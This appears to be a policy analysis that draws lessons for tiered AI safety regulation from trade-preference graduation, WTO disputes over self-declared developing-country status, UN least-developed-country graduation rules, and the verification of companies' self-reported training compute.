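The EU relies on published criteria partly because it lost a WTO case. In the early 2000s it gave extra tariff cuts to twelve countries to help them fight drug production and trafficking. Eleven were in Latin America, and the twelfth was Pakistan. India, which competes with Pakistan in textiles, complained to the WTO. The first panel to hear the case, *EC – Tariff Preferences*, held that a donor had to give identical preferences to all developing countries, with an exception for the least developed.

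In April 2004 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading but still found against the EU. The Enabling Clause requires preferences to respond to the "development, financial and trade needs" of developing countries, and the judges reasoned that these needs differ. A donor may therefore treat beneficiaries differently, but it must identify the need by an objective standard and offer the same treatment to every country that shares it.

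The drug preferences failed this test because the EU had limited them to a closed list of twelve countries. Its regulation contained no criteria for choosing those countries, adding others with drug problems, or removing any that had solved theirs. The EU replaced the list with GSP+, which is open to any country that meets its conditions. One condition under the 2026 law is that a country depends on a narrow range of exports, measured by whether its seven largest product groups make up more than 75 per cent of its sales to the EU of products the scheme covers.

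The EU now defends graduation in the same terms. It argues in the preamble to its new law that countries in the two upper income groups no longer share the needs of poorer ones, so excluding them is not unjustified discrimination, and that letting them stay would expose poorer exporters to more competition.

### Whether removed countries opened their own markets

Lighter treatment is supposed to give a country time to prepare for full obligations. *The perversity of preferences* (Özden and Reinhardt, 2005) tested whether it does, using data on 154 developing countries between 1976 and 2000. It found that countries that had lost GSP adopted more liberal trade policies than those that remained eligible.

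The explanation is probably political. In ordinary trade negotiations, exporters gain access to foreign markets when their own government cuts its tariffs, so they have a reason to push for cuts. GSP gives them access without any concession at home, so industries that want protection face less opposition. Hoekman and Özden's *Trade Preferences and Differential Treatment of Developing Countries* describes preferences and the freedom to keep protective policies as two central parts of special treatment. If the political explanation is right, preferences make countries more likely to use that freedom.

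A simple comparison between the two groups would mislead, because donors do not remove countries at random. Successful exporters are more likely both to lose preferences and to liberalise for unrelated reasons. South Korea began a programme of tariff cuts in 1984, five years before it left the American scheme, and Hong Kong and Singapore already had almost no tariffs to cut. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, as when India lost its preferences in 2019 because the United States considered its market too closed.

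Özden and Reinhardt correct for this problem statistically in their working paper, *The Perversity of Preferences* (2002), and their results hold up under several other measures of trade policy. Such corrections usually require a factor that affects whether a country loses its preferences but has no other link to its trade policy. That factor is hard to find in the American scheme, because the president must consider a country's openness before acting. The study is therefore good evidence that countries did not generally retreat into protection after graduating, but weaker evidence that graduation caused them to open up. Özden and Reinhardt go further and suggest that developing countries may do best by fully joining the ordinary system of mutual concessions.

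### What happened to exports

The effect of graduation on exports is hard to isolate for similar reasons. The four Asian economies all later became rich, but the United States had graduated them because they were succeeding. American imports from South Korea dipped after 1989, but by then the Korean currency had gained about 30 per cent against the dollar in three years and Korean wages had risen quickly. Either change could have affected exports more than the loss of a small tariff advantage.

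The expiry of the American scheme is a later and larger test, because all 119 beneficiaries lost their preferences on the same day, whatever their income or trade policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)* (2023) reports that $16.9 billion of goods entered duty-free under the scheme in 2020. In 2022, the United States imported $21.5 billion of goods that would have qualified, about 27 per cent more. The scheme's supporters estimated that importers paid at least $2.6 billion in tariffs on such goods between January 2021 and April 2023, or about 5 per cent of the goods' value at the 2022 rate of trade.

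These figures suggest that trade did not collapse, but they do not show that the preferences were worthless. The pandemic had depressed trade in 2020, and prices rose sharply over the next two years. The 2020 figure also leaves out qualifying goods whose importers never claimed the preference. When Congress renewed the scheme after earlier lapses, it had usually refunded the tariffs, so some importers probably kept buying in the hope of a refund.

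A lapse also harms exporters less than a graduation in one respect, because every country in the scheme loses its preference at once. A Thai exporter and a Brazilian one then pay the same new tariff, whereas if Thailand graduated alone, its buyers could switch to a Brazilian supplier that still had the preference. The figures for 2022 therefore probably understate what a country loses when it graduates alone.

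The damage also depends on how much warning countries get. *The Dark Side of the Generalized System of Preferences* points out that a donor can end its scheme unilaterally, and that doing so at short notice could leave recipients with too many factories in industries that would not have grown so large under free trade. The four Asian economies had about eleven months to adjust in 1989, while Turkey had less than three in 2019.

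### What carries over to AI tiers

The principle from *EC – Tariff Preferences* does not bind AI regulators, but it would suit them. A law that listed particular companies as upper-tier developers, without saying how others would join them or how they could leave, would repeat the mistake of the drug preferences. Thresholds in compute or revenue easily avoid this mistake. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models is a harder case, because the AI Act lists seven criteria without weighting them, so a developer can't predict whether a rival with a similar model would get the same treatment. The World Internet Conference's three proposed criteria for states have the same weakness.

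South Korea's case also supports keeping some discretion. The administration could act on evidence of Korean competitiveness that the income figure did not yet reflect, much as a regulator might act on alarming test results from a model below a compute threshold. But when that discretion is wide, as it was in the cases of Turkey and India, other governments cannot tell whether a decision is a judgement about development or a move in a trade dispute.

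Özden and Reinhardt's finding is only suggestive for AI. A developer with no duty to write a safety framework may also put off building the expertise to write one, so a long stay in the lower tier could leave it less prepared to graduate. But the political mechanism in trade depends on exporters who gain from bargaining. AI developers have no obvious equivalent gain, because accepting heavier safety duties does not win them access to anything unless a treaty adds a bargain of the kind Stauffacher proposes.

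Trade preferences differ from AI safety tiers most in who is harmed by a late graduation. If the EU lets a country keep its preferences for two years too long, the EU collects less in tariffs and poorer exporters face somewhat more competition, but the EU can end the preferences later with little lasting harm. Donors can therefore wait for three years of data. If a developer stays in the lower tier for two years too long, its model could harm the public, and a theft of the model's parameters cannot be undone. An AI regulator that copied the three-year test would be considering only fairness to the developer, when it also needs to protect the public.

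Such a test is even less suitable for AI because AI changes much faster than a country's economy. South Korea spent 13 years in the American scheme, which began in 1976. The compute used in notable training runs rises 64- to 125-fold in three years at the growth rates that Erben and colleagues report. A developer could go from training an ordinary model to training one of the largest in the world before the averaging period ended, and the EU's rule would then give it at least another year.

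Countries that granted preferences also protected their own interests, which complicates any lesson from their choices. One stated aim of the EU scheme is to avoid harm to European industry. Under the new law, the Commission must immediately suspend a country's preference if rice imports from that country exceed their ten-year average by 45 per cent and it has more than a small share of the EU market. The rule applies even to least developed countries such as Cambodia, whose need for help has not changed. The EU can also withdraw preferences from a country that fails to take back its own migrants. A government that hosts leading AI companies would be similarly tempted to set the line between tiers where it burdened foreign competitors most.

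Finally, government inaction has opposite effects in trade preferences and AI safety. When Congress failed to renew the American preferences, every beneficiary began paying the full tariff, as if all of them had graduated at once. If a legislature lets an AI safety law expire, developers have no duties under it, and if a regulator never designates a developer, that developer keeps its lighter duties.

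## Who decides status: the dispute over self-declared developing countries

In a trade preference scheme, the donor government decides when a country graduates. The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), however, do not define "developing country", and according to the WTO's guide, members announce for themselves whether they are developed or developing. Other members can challenge a country's use of the provisions for developing countries but have no agreed test to apply. Only the least developed countries are identified by set criteria, which come from the United Nations.

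AI regulators face a similar problem, because a company's tier often depends on a figure that the company reports about itself.

### What developing-country status gives a member

Special and differential treatment covers provisions that give developing countries lighter duties, longer deadlines or help. The WTO's secretariat has counted 157 of them, according to the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). One lets developing countries spend up to 10 per cent of the value of production on the farm subsidies that distort trade most, while developed countries may spend up to 5 per cent, as The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics* explains. A country with farm output worth $100 billion could therefore spend an extra $5 billion on these subsidies by calling itself developing.

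The developing-country label does not guarantee every benefit, because a country that joins the WTO must negotiate its terms with the existing members. China joined as a developing country in 2001 but accepted a subsidy cap of 8.5 per cent. In *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, a commentary for Sweden's National Board of Trade, Lenk describes China's terms as far stricter than those of most other developing members. The label is more useful in new negotiations, where a self-declared developing country can ask for lighter obligations from the start. More than 75 per cent of members have access to special treatment, according to a British report quoted in the American paper.

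### The American proposal of 2019

In January 2019 the United States argued that self-declaration no longer reflected how far members' levels of development had diverged. *Self-Declared Development Status Risks Institutional Irrelevance* (United States, 2019) pointed out that the number of extremely poor people in Sub-Saharan Africa rose from 327 million to 413 million between 1993 and 2015, while other economies advanced substantially. The American ambassador later noted that China's income per person was almost 20 per cent below Kenya's in 1995 and nearly four times Kenya's by 2020, yet China could still claim the same treatment (*Statement As Delivered by Ambassador Dennis Shea*, 2020).

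The Americans also worried that if a large exporter could declare itself developing and decline to make a serious offer, other countries would hold back their own offers and the negotiation would produce little. They added that poor countries lose too, because concessions that every country can claim have to be small.

Their remedy was a draft decision, the United States' *Procedures to Strengthen the Negotiating Function of the WTO* (2019). A member would give up special treatment in current and future negotiations if it met any one of four criteria:

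- it belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, or had begun the process of joining;
- it belonged to the G20 group of large economies;
- the World Bank had classed it as high-income for three years in a row;
- it had accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of world trade in goods for three years in a row.

Rights under existing agreements would have stayed the same. A member that met a criterion could still ask for flexibility for a particular need, and negotiators in a given sector could agree to exclude more countries.

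The next table applies the criteria to eight members as they stood in 2019. The trade shares of Thailand, Argentina and the Philippines come from *Which WTO Members Are Covered by Conditions i-iv of the US paper* (2019), by the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries.

| Member | OECD | G20 | High income | 0.5% of world trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
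| Singapore | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Costa Rica | Joining | No | No | No |
| Argentina | No | Yes | No | No (0.35%) |
| Thailand | No | No | No | Yes (1.29%) |
| Philippines | No | No | No | No (0.45%) |

Seven of the eight would have lost eligibility, and the Philippines would have kept it by 0.05 percentage points. Only the income criterion directly measures how rich a country's people are. G20 membership and trade share mostly measure size, so they would exclude India, which is large but poor. The focus on size follows from the American concern with bargaining, since an exemption for a large trader hurts other members more than one for a small trader.

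### The defence of self-declaration

China, India, South Africa and Venezuela replied within weeks, and by March 2019 six more countries had signed their paper. They saw special treatment as part of the original bargain. The Permanent Mission of India's *General Council Meeting* calls it an entitlement that "developing countries have paid for", meaning that they had accepted other obligations in return. On this view, the United States was asking them to give up that entitlement and offering nothing in exchange.

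Their other main argument was that the gap in living standards remained. The Permanent Mission of India's *Agenda Item 10* put India's annual income per person at under $2,500 and America's at perhaps 25 times as much, and argued that it would be unfair to group the two together. India also objected to using G20 membership as a test of development. The South Centre's *Systemic implications of US proposal* (2019) objected that some of the criteria had nothing to do with trade.

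The signatories included Kenya and Pakistan, the two countries that Shea compared with China. Neither met any of the four criteria, so both would have kept their special treatment. According to the American argument, they would also have gained from China's exclusion. They may have feared that once members accepted outside criteria, the next set would cover them too.

The two sides were answering different questions. Other members lose more from an exemption when the exempt country trades more, while a country's ability to carry out a rule depends on its money and staff. India can be a major exporter and still lack the means to modernise every port, so a single label cannot describe both its trade and its capacity. It is also uncertain how much harm the label did. The Institute for International Trade, at the University of Adelaide, argues that conflict over special treatment narrowed the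 agreement on fisheries subsidies, while Lenk notes that people dispute how much claims to developing-country status have changed the outcome of negotiations.

### Settling flexibility one agreement at a time

Norway and seven other members, including Canada, Mexico, Singapore and Hong Kong, tried to avoid the question of status. Their 2019 paper, *Pursuing the Development Dimension in WTO Rule-Making Efforts*, favoured working out in each negotiation what flexibility members needed. Under this approach, a country might need ten years to set up a food-safety laboratory but no extra time to publish its tariffs. Mexico, Singapore and Hong Kong would all have lost eligibility under the American criteria.

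The drawback is that members have to argue about flexibility again in every negotiation, and a large country can hold up each one. By 2026 the United States had moved partway towards Norway's position. It said the criteria need not be those of 2019 and proposed a hybrid, with general criteria for all agreements and extra ones where a negotiation required them. It gave the example of a negotiation in which the dominant producers are lower-middle-income countries, which an income test alone would exempt.

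The WTO normally decides by consensus, so any member can block new criteria for developing-country status, including a member that would lose its special treatment under them. An AI treaty that let states declare their own tier and left the criteria until later would give them the same veto.

### Giving up the claims and keeping the label

While the formal proposal stalled, Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Costa Rica announced between March 2019 and March 2020 that they would voluntarily forgo special treatment in current and future negotiations. The Global Solutions Initiative also lists Taiwan, a WTO member under the name Chinese Taipei. The four that the American paper names all continued to call themselves developing countries.

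Shaw (2026), in testimony to a US congressional committee, credits American pressure for the decisions by Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. Brazil also received US support for its bid to join the OECD in return. India had more to lose and received no such offer, and it gave up nothing. When graduation is voluntary in this way, the countries that graduate are those that value the benefit least or have been offered something in return.

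China followed on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced at a meeting in New York that it would not seek new special treatment in current and future WTO negotiations. It kept a good deal:

- its status as a developing member;
- its rights under the special provisions of existing agreements, including those in its terms of accession;
- solutions already agreed with other members in current negotiations;
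- its status as a developing country in every other international organisation and treaty.

In its position paper, China also said it would forgo special treatment in the talks on fisheries subsidies if the final rules properly addressed its "core concerns" (Kanth, 2025, *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status*). The United States cites such conditions as a reason to doubt the pledge.

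China gave up little in the short run with the announcement, because the WTO had few negotiations under way. The former American negotiator Wendy Cutler welcomed it but expected "little practical effect", according to Bloomberg's *China to stop claiming special WTO benefits that rankled U.S* (2025). But Lenk thinks China lost a tactical advantage, since it can no longer demand lighter obligations in new agreements. The WTO's director-general called the announcement "a pivotal moment", according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025).

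Developing-country status remains valuable outside trade. Under the climate treaties, developed countries are supposed to help poorer ones pay for climate measures, and China's status excuses it from contributing to the $100 billion a year they promised. China states in its paper that its decision sets no precedent for any other treaty. China could therefore still claim lighter duties as a developing country under an AI agreement, even after giving up new claims at the WTO.

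### The ministerial conference of 2026

Trade ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 adopted a decision to improve how special treatment works in two existing agreements, one on food safety and animal and plant health and the other on technical standards for products. Negotiators had already settled the text in Geneva, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

WTO members did not agree on who should be eligible for special treatment. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *14th WTO Ministerial Conference*, the American delegation argued that self-designation was at the root of the WTO's dysfunction, and China replied that outside criteria would marginalise the most vulnerable members. A draft declaration would have included special treatment in a programme of reform talks and asked officials for concrete recommendations by the next conference. The World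 Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) confirms that ministers adopted neither the declaration nor the work plan.

The talks continued in Geneva but made little progress. Kanth's *Majority reject WTO reform proposals amid credibility concerns* (2026) reports that most members rejected any change to self-designation at meetings on 30 June and 1 July, though the account relies on unnamed envoys and is hostile to the reform agenda. In October, Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reported that members were aiming for some kind of outcome at the next conference, due in 2028, but judged that they were more realistically "treading water".

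Members have argued about status for seven years, but they can evidently still agree on what a specific provision should do. In July they approved a decision on technology transfer to the least developed countries. On 26 November they discussed simpler procedures for countries that restrict imports during a balance-of-payments crisis, and more flexibility for the least developed countries in valuing goods at customs. The WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026) records that many members welcomed this approach.

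### How the Trade Facilitation Agreement schedules duties

The WTO had already tried to avoid the problem of status in its Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in 2017 and aims to speed goods through customs. *Special and Differential Treatment in the Area of Trade Facilitation*, an OECD study, explains that members decided in 2004 that the extent and timing of a country's commitments should depend on its capacity to carry them out. Each developing country sorts the agreement's provisions into three categories and notifies the other members of the result.

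| Category | What the country commits to | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Applying the provision as soon as the agreement takes effect | Publishing customs rules and fees |
| B | Applying it by a later date that the country names | Processing documents before goods arrive |
| C | Applying it by a later date, after receiving help | One electronic portal for all import and export papers |

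The least developed countries get an extra year for Category A and more time to name their dates. A developing country that is falling behind can extend a date once by up to 18 months without anyone's permission, provided it gives 120 days' notice. For a longer or second extension, it must ask the committee that runs the agreement.

Countries still enter this system by calling themselves developing, but the label alone does not excuse them from any duty. To delay a duty, a country has to name the provision and set a date that other members can see and hold it to. China insisted on the same developing-country status as Kenya but took on nearly all the duties at once. By its own account, it put 94 per cent of the provisions in Category A, only four in Category B and none in Category C, and carried out the four well ahead of schedule.

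The agreement has two weaknesses as a model. Category C depends on donors, and EconoTimes' *WTO Members Renew Year-End Goal for Trade Facilitation Review* (2026) reported that developing countries worried about uncertain funding for the facility that provides the help. Countries also benefit from carrying out these duties, because faster customs saves their own traders money, whereas an AI safety duty mostly protects other people. A state or company that set its own dates for AI safety duties would therefore have more reason to choose late ones.

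### Self-reported training compute

Unlike the WTO, AI regulators define the upper tier with a number, but they depend on companies to report their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to verify those reports. The European Commission can demand documents, but this helps only if companies supply accurate ones.

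A company could cheat by understating a training run or not declaring it. Erben and colleagues examine several checks, each more effective against one kind of cheating than the other.

A regulator can require both parameter-based and chip-based estimates of a training run's compute and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so small lies are hard to detect. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could report 0.9 × 10^25, just below the EU's threshold, and the gap would look like ordinary measurement error. If it falsified the inputs to both estimates consistently, the two would match.

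Electricity use provides a third estimate, because the AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy use. If Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B lasted the 67 days estimated earlier, it took about 26 million chip-hours. Each H100 chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, so the chips alone would have used up to about 18 gigawatt-hours. A developer that halved its compute figure would have to halve its electricity figure to match, and the power company keeps its own record of the electricity used. But a data centre's meter does not separate one training run from other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms.

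If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records give an upper limit on the size of a training run without relying on the developer's word. If that limit is 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer used no other provider, its model is below the EU's threshold.

That condition is the weak point, because a developer can split its work among several providers. Some developers also own their data centres or belong to the same company as the cloud provider, so the second record is not independent. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need another government's cooperation to demand records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof.

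Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing jobs. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Even at that accuracy, a regulator would get many false positives. Suppose 200 of 10,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time about both kinds of job. It would find 190 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 490 others.

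To find undeclared training runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and could keep a map of large clusters. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak, a cluster that size would reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the EU's upper tier, in about three days. A cluster with a tenth of the chips could reach it in a month without having to be reported, so the order's reporting threshold would miss many clusters capable of training an upper-tier model.

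Engineers know how many chips a training run used and how long it lasted, so they can expose a false declaration even if it matches the company's records. They can also report a run that nobody declared. The AI Act already extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act and protects them from retaliation, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether that is enough. Whistleblower protection would help most against deliberate fraud. When a company's lawyers have found a favourable way to count synthetic data, its engineers may not know there is anything to report.

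Counters built into the chips would be a stronger check. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults. Ansari thinks a determined owner could tamper with them, and he cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Secure counters would matter most for treaties, where one government has to check another that may be helping its companies to cheat.

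### When self-declaration works

Self-reporting with weak penalties has also worked poorly at the WTO. Members must notify the organisation of their subsidies every two years. According to the American paper, 113 of the 166 members had not submitted their 2025 notification by the last committee meeting of that year, and about half had still not submitted the one for 2021. Many of the notifications submitted were incomplete. Some governments lack the staff to prepare them, but the others face only public criticism if they fail to report.

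The EU and the United States both propose treating measures that a country has notified more favorably than those it has not. The US proposal would let the country correct the omission before anyone acted against it. An AI regulator could apply the same principle by presuming that a model belongs in the upper tier until its developer has documented its training compute. The developer would then need to produce evidence to stay in the lower tier. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated untested models similarly.

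Publishing the claim also helps, because it lets people who know things the regulator doesn't dispute it. A country's status at the WTO is public. In the EU, the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a developer that thinks its model falls below the threshold makes no public statement saying so, which leaves rivals, former employees and outside researchers with no claim to dispute. The developer could publish one sentence saying that it used less than 10^25 FLOP, which would reveal little about the model's design.

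Publicizing an actor's claim about its own status is of little use without a standard to judge it by. China openly calls itself a developing country, and many governments object, but they cannot show that the claim is wrong because the WTO agreements set no criteria for that status. A claim about training compute is easier to contest, provided the law defines which operations count.

A wrong declaration also does less damage when it affects only a specific duty. A country that wrongly calls itself developing can claim special treatment in every negotiation, whereas one that wrongly puts a customs provision in Category C delays only that provision. States could submit similar schedules under an AI treaty. A poor country about to host its first large data centre might promise to report accidents immediately, pass a licensing law within two years, and evaluate models itself once richer members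 had trained its staff.

The dates would need a different basis from those in the customs agreement. If a country is late in building its electronic portal, its own traders wait longer at the border, but a model trained before the country has inspectors could harm people anywhere. The treaty could therefore let each state choose its own timetable, provided nobody trains a model above the threshold on its territory until the supervisory duties are in force or inspectors from another member have agreed to do the work.

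## How much notice to give, and whether an actor can move back down

States that set their own timetables, as under the customs agreement, also choose how much notice they get. Countries that leave the United Nations' category of least developed countries (LDCs) have less say over the date, but they have years to prepare. LDC status gives them duty-free access to many markets, extra aid and exemptions from some trade rules, so they have a lot to lose when they graduate. The UN has therefore developed unusually detailed rules for entering the category, preparing to leave it and leaving.

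### The UN's procedure for least developed countries

The Committee for Development Policy, a group of experts who advise the UN's Economic and Social Council, reviews the list of LDCs every three years. *The Least Developed Country Category* (2024), a guide from the UN's economic department (UN DESA), sets out the committee's three criteria. The first is national income per person. The second is the human assets index, which combines six measures of health and education, such as child mortality and adult literacy. The third is the economic and environmental vulnerability index, which combines eight measures, such as dependence on a few exports and the number of people affected by disasters. A higher score on this index means a more vulnerable country.

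The table lists the thresholds from the 2024 review and Bangladesh's results in 2024 and 2026. The 2026 figures come from LightCastle Partners' *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a later assessment by the committee.

| Criterion | To enter | To leave | Bangladesh, 2024 | Bangladesh, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above | $2,684 | $2,921 |
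| Human assets index | 60 or below | 66 or above | 77.5 | 79.4 |
| Vulnerability index | 36 or above | 32 or below | 21.9 | 23.7 |

The index thresholds stayed the same in 2024, as the UN Committee for Development Policy (2023) had decided. The income thresholds follow the World Bank's definition of a low-income country, and the threshold for leaving had risen to $1,346 by 2026.

To leave the category, a country must do more than stop meeting the entry thresholds. A country can enter only if it meets all three entry thresholds at one review. It becomes eligible to leave after meeting two of the three exit thresholds at two reviews in a row. The income needed to leave is also 20 per cent higher than the limit for entry. A country with an income of $1,200 per person, a human assets score of 63 and a vulnerability score of 34 would therefore keep its current status, whether in or out of the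 category. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2024) also lets a country qualify to leave on income alone, at $3,912 per person, about three times the ordinary exit threshold.

A country can join only with its government's consent, but it can graduate without it. When the country first meets the exit criteria, UN agencies study its vulnerabilities and estimate what it would lose, and its government gives its views. If it meets the criteria again three years later, the committee can recommend graduation. The Economic and Social Council endorses the recommendation, and the General Assembly takes note. The country then has three years to prepare, or up to five in special circumstances, and keeps all its benefits during that time. The process therefore takes at least six years from first meeting the criteria to exit. The committee then monitors the country every year for three years and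 again at two triennial reviews, while donors are supposed to withdraw their support gradually.

The UN Committee for Development Policy now thinks three years of preparation is too short. Its *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category* (2025) reports that countries have consistently needed five, and the committee intends to recommend five as a rule. It also proposes a nine-year transition after graduation, with a procedure for readmitting countries that stop meeting the exit criteria during that time. Without such a procedure, a country that graduated and then fell back to the scores in the example above could not return, because it would not be poor or vulnerable enough to enter.

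Angola qualified for graduation on income alone, thanks to its oil, but the price of oil dropped before it graduated. By 2024 it no longer qualified. Its income per person was $2,027, above the ordinary threshold but far below the one for graduating on income alone, and it failed both of the other criteria. Its graduation now has no date. If the UN had moved Angola out as soon as it first qualified, the country would have lost its benefits because of a temporary boom.

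### Bangladesh's third graduation date

Bangladesh joined the UN's list of least developed countries (LDCs) in 1975 and met all three exit criteria in 2018 and 2021. It was due to leave in 2024, but the UN postponed its exit to 24 November 2026 because of the pandemic. The UN Committee for Development Policy concluded in *Monitoring of countries graduating from the list of LDCs* (2024) that Bangladesh did not need more time. Bangladeshi businesses kept asking for another delay. Khatun recounts in *Deferring Bangladesh’s LDC graduation and the road ahead* (2026) that the interim government first seemed to favour one and then decided against it.

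Bangladesh's newly elected government took office on 17 February 2026 and asked for three more years the next day. The committee replied in May that an extension would be appropriate if Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reforms, but it did not endorse the full three years. The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) quotes the committee's view that a shorter extension "would appear more conducive for a sustainable graduation". LightCastle Partners and the Atlantic Council both say the committee recommended the three years Bangladesh requested, which does not fit that passage.

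On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly postponed Bangladesh's graduation from least developed country (LDC) status to 24 November 2029 and gave Nepal the same extension. No country opposed the resolution, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). Ireland supported it on behalf of the European Union and urged Bangladesh to continue its reforms. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who was president of the Assembly that year, chaired the meeting.

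### Whether Bangladesh needed the time

Under the committee's 2025 policy, a country can get an extension if outside shocks seriously disrupt its preparations or create a significant risk that it will stop meeting the criteria. Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms* reports that the committee expected Bangladesh to stay above every threshold in the near and medium term, so the case for delay depended on disrupted preparations.

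Bangladesh had faced real disruption. It gets 78 per cent of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar, and the war that broke out in Iran on 28 February 2026 threatened that supply. The country had also changed government after the 2024 uprising, and it was hosting more than a million Rohingya refugees with shrinking international help. But Bangladesh filed its request ten days before the war began, and the committee had already considered several of the other shocks in 2024, when it found no need for more time.

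The most common argument for delay was the loss of duty-free access to Europe. The WTO projected in 2020 that graduation would cut Bangladesh's exports by $5.3 billion, or 14.3 per cent. According to LightCastle Partners, the UN's trade and development agency later projected falls of 28 to 32 per cent, depending on which preferences remained. The government cited losses of $17.5 billion a year in its request. However, the losses in Europe would not have begun in November 2026, because the EU keeps its duty-free access open for three years after a country graduates. Bangladesh would have had that access until late 2029 without a delay and can now expect it until late 2032, fourteen years after it first qualified to graduate.

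The committee argued for a shorter extension because a longer stay also delays the benefits of leaving, especially the pressure to stop depending on preferences and make more valuable goods. Özden and Reinhardt found that countries opened their markets more after losing preferences, which lends this some support. In addition, Bangladesh's most pressing problems are domestic, and extra time alone will not solve them. Bad loans rose from 30.6 per cent of bank lending in December 2025 to 32.26 per cent three months later, and the government collects only about 6.8 per cent of GDP in taxes.

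The UN has little power to make Bangladesh use the time well. Graduation does not depend on banking or tax reform, and there is no penalty for failing to carry out those reforms. The committee has said it will not support another extension, but the General Assembly can grant one anyway. By mid-November 2026 Bangladesh was drawing up a three-year action plan, according to Xinhua's *Bangladesh seeks World Bank support for trade reforms, export diversification* (2026).

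Nepal had a weaker position. In 2022 the committee had found Nepal's income per person still below the exit threshold, so the country qualified on the other two criteria. Its government cited geopolitical tensions, a weak recovery, slow preparations and risks to jobs and exports, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal moves to defer LDC graduation until 2029* (2026). The United Nations' *Nepal graduation status* records that the committee supported an extension linked to a clear plan with deadlines. The two countries got identical extensions despite having very different margins. The Assembly seems to have followed custom, since all five earlier extensions had also lasted three years. A regulator that grants one company a standard delay can expect the next company to ask for the same, however well prepared that company is.

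### India's claim to a fresh transition period

India argued at the WTO that it was entitled to more time, whereas Bangladesh had to ask for it. The WTO's agreement on subsidies bans export subsidies, which are payments or tax breaks that depend on a company's exports. It exempted the least developed countries and a list of other poor countries, including India, until their income per person reached $1,000. Members later specified that a country had to stay above $1,000 in 1990 dollars for three years in a row before losing the exemption. The other developing countries got eight years to phase out their subsidies.

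India passed the income test with its figures for 2013 to 2015. In 2018 the United States brought a case (DS541) against Indian programmes that it valued at more than $7 billion a year. Under the agreement, a listed country becomes subject to the rule for other developing countries when it reaches $1,000. India read this as giving it the same eight years, starting when it graduated. It argued that any other reading would deny poorer developing countries the time to adjust that richer ones got.

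The panel rejected this argument in October 2019. The text gives developing countries eight years "from the date of entry into force of the WTO Agreement", which was 1 January 1995, so the period ended for everyone at the start of 2003, long before India outgrew its exemption. The panel recommended that India withdraw the prohibited subsidies within 90 to 180 days, depending on the programme. India appealed in November 2019, weeks before the WTO's Appellate Body lost the judges it needed to hear cases. The two governments settled the dispute in 2023, before any higher body had ruled on the question.

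The panel's reading follows the text closely, but India had a point about fairness. The drafters tied the transition to the date of the agreement, so a country that graduated late got no time to adjust. Similarly, the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were already on sale before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that trains its first model above the compute threshold in 2028 gets no such period. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the US Congress, would instead give developers 90 days to publish a safety framework from the date they become large, so late arrivals would get as much time as early ones.

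### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

The gap between the UN's entry and exit thresholds also prevents countries from switching back and forth. American securities law does the same for companies. Once a listed company becomes an "accelerated filer", it must file its annual report sooner and have an outside auditor check its financial controls. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, a company entered this tier when outside investors held shares worth at least $75 million and it had substantial revenue. It left if the value of those shares fell below $60 million. The thresholds for the next tier up were $700 million to enter and $560 million to leave.

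Suppose the value of a company's shares moves around the $75 million threshold for six years.

| Year | Value of shares | Tier with one threshold, $75 million | Tier with exit below $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $72 million | Lower | Lower |
| 2 | $78 million | Upper | Upper |
| 3 | $71 million | Lower | Upper |
| 4 | $79 million | Upper | Upper |
| 5 | $73 million | Lower | Upper |
| 6 | $58 million | Lower | Lower |

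With a single threshold, the company changes tier four times and has to hire auditors, dismiss them and hire them again. A separate exit threshold reduces this to two changes. The gap between the thresholds also makes it more expensive to leave the tier on purpose. In year 2, the company would need to lose about 4 per cent of its value to get below $75 million, but about 23 per cent to get below $60 million. The gap does not discourage a company from stopping short of the tier in the first place.

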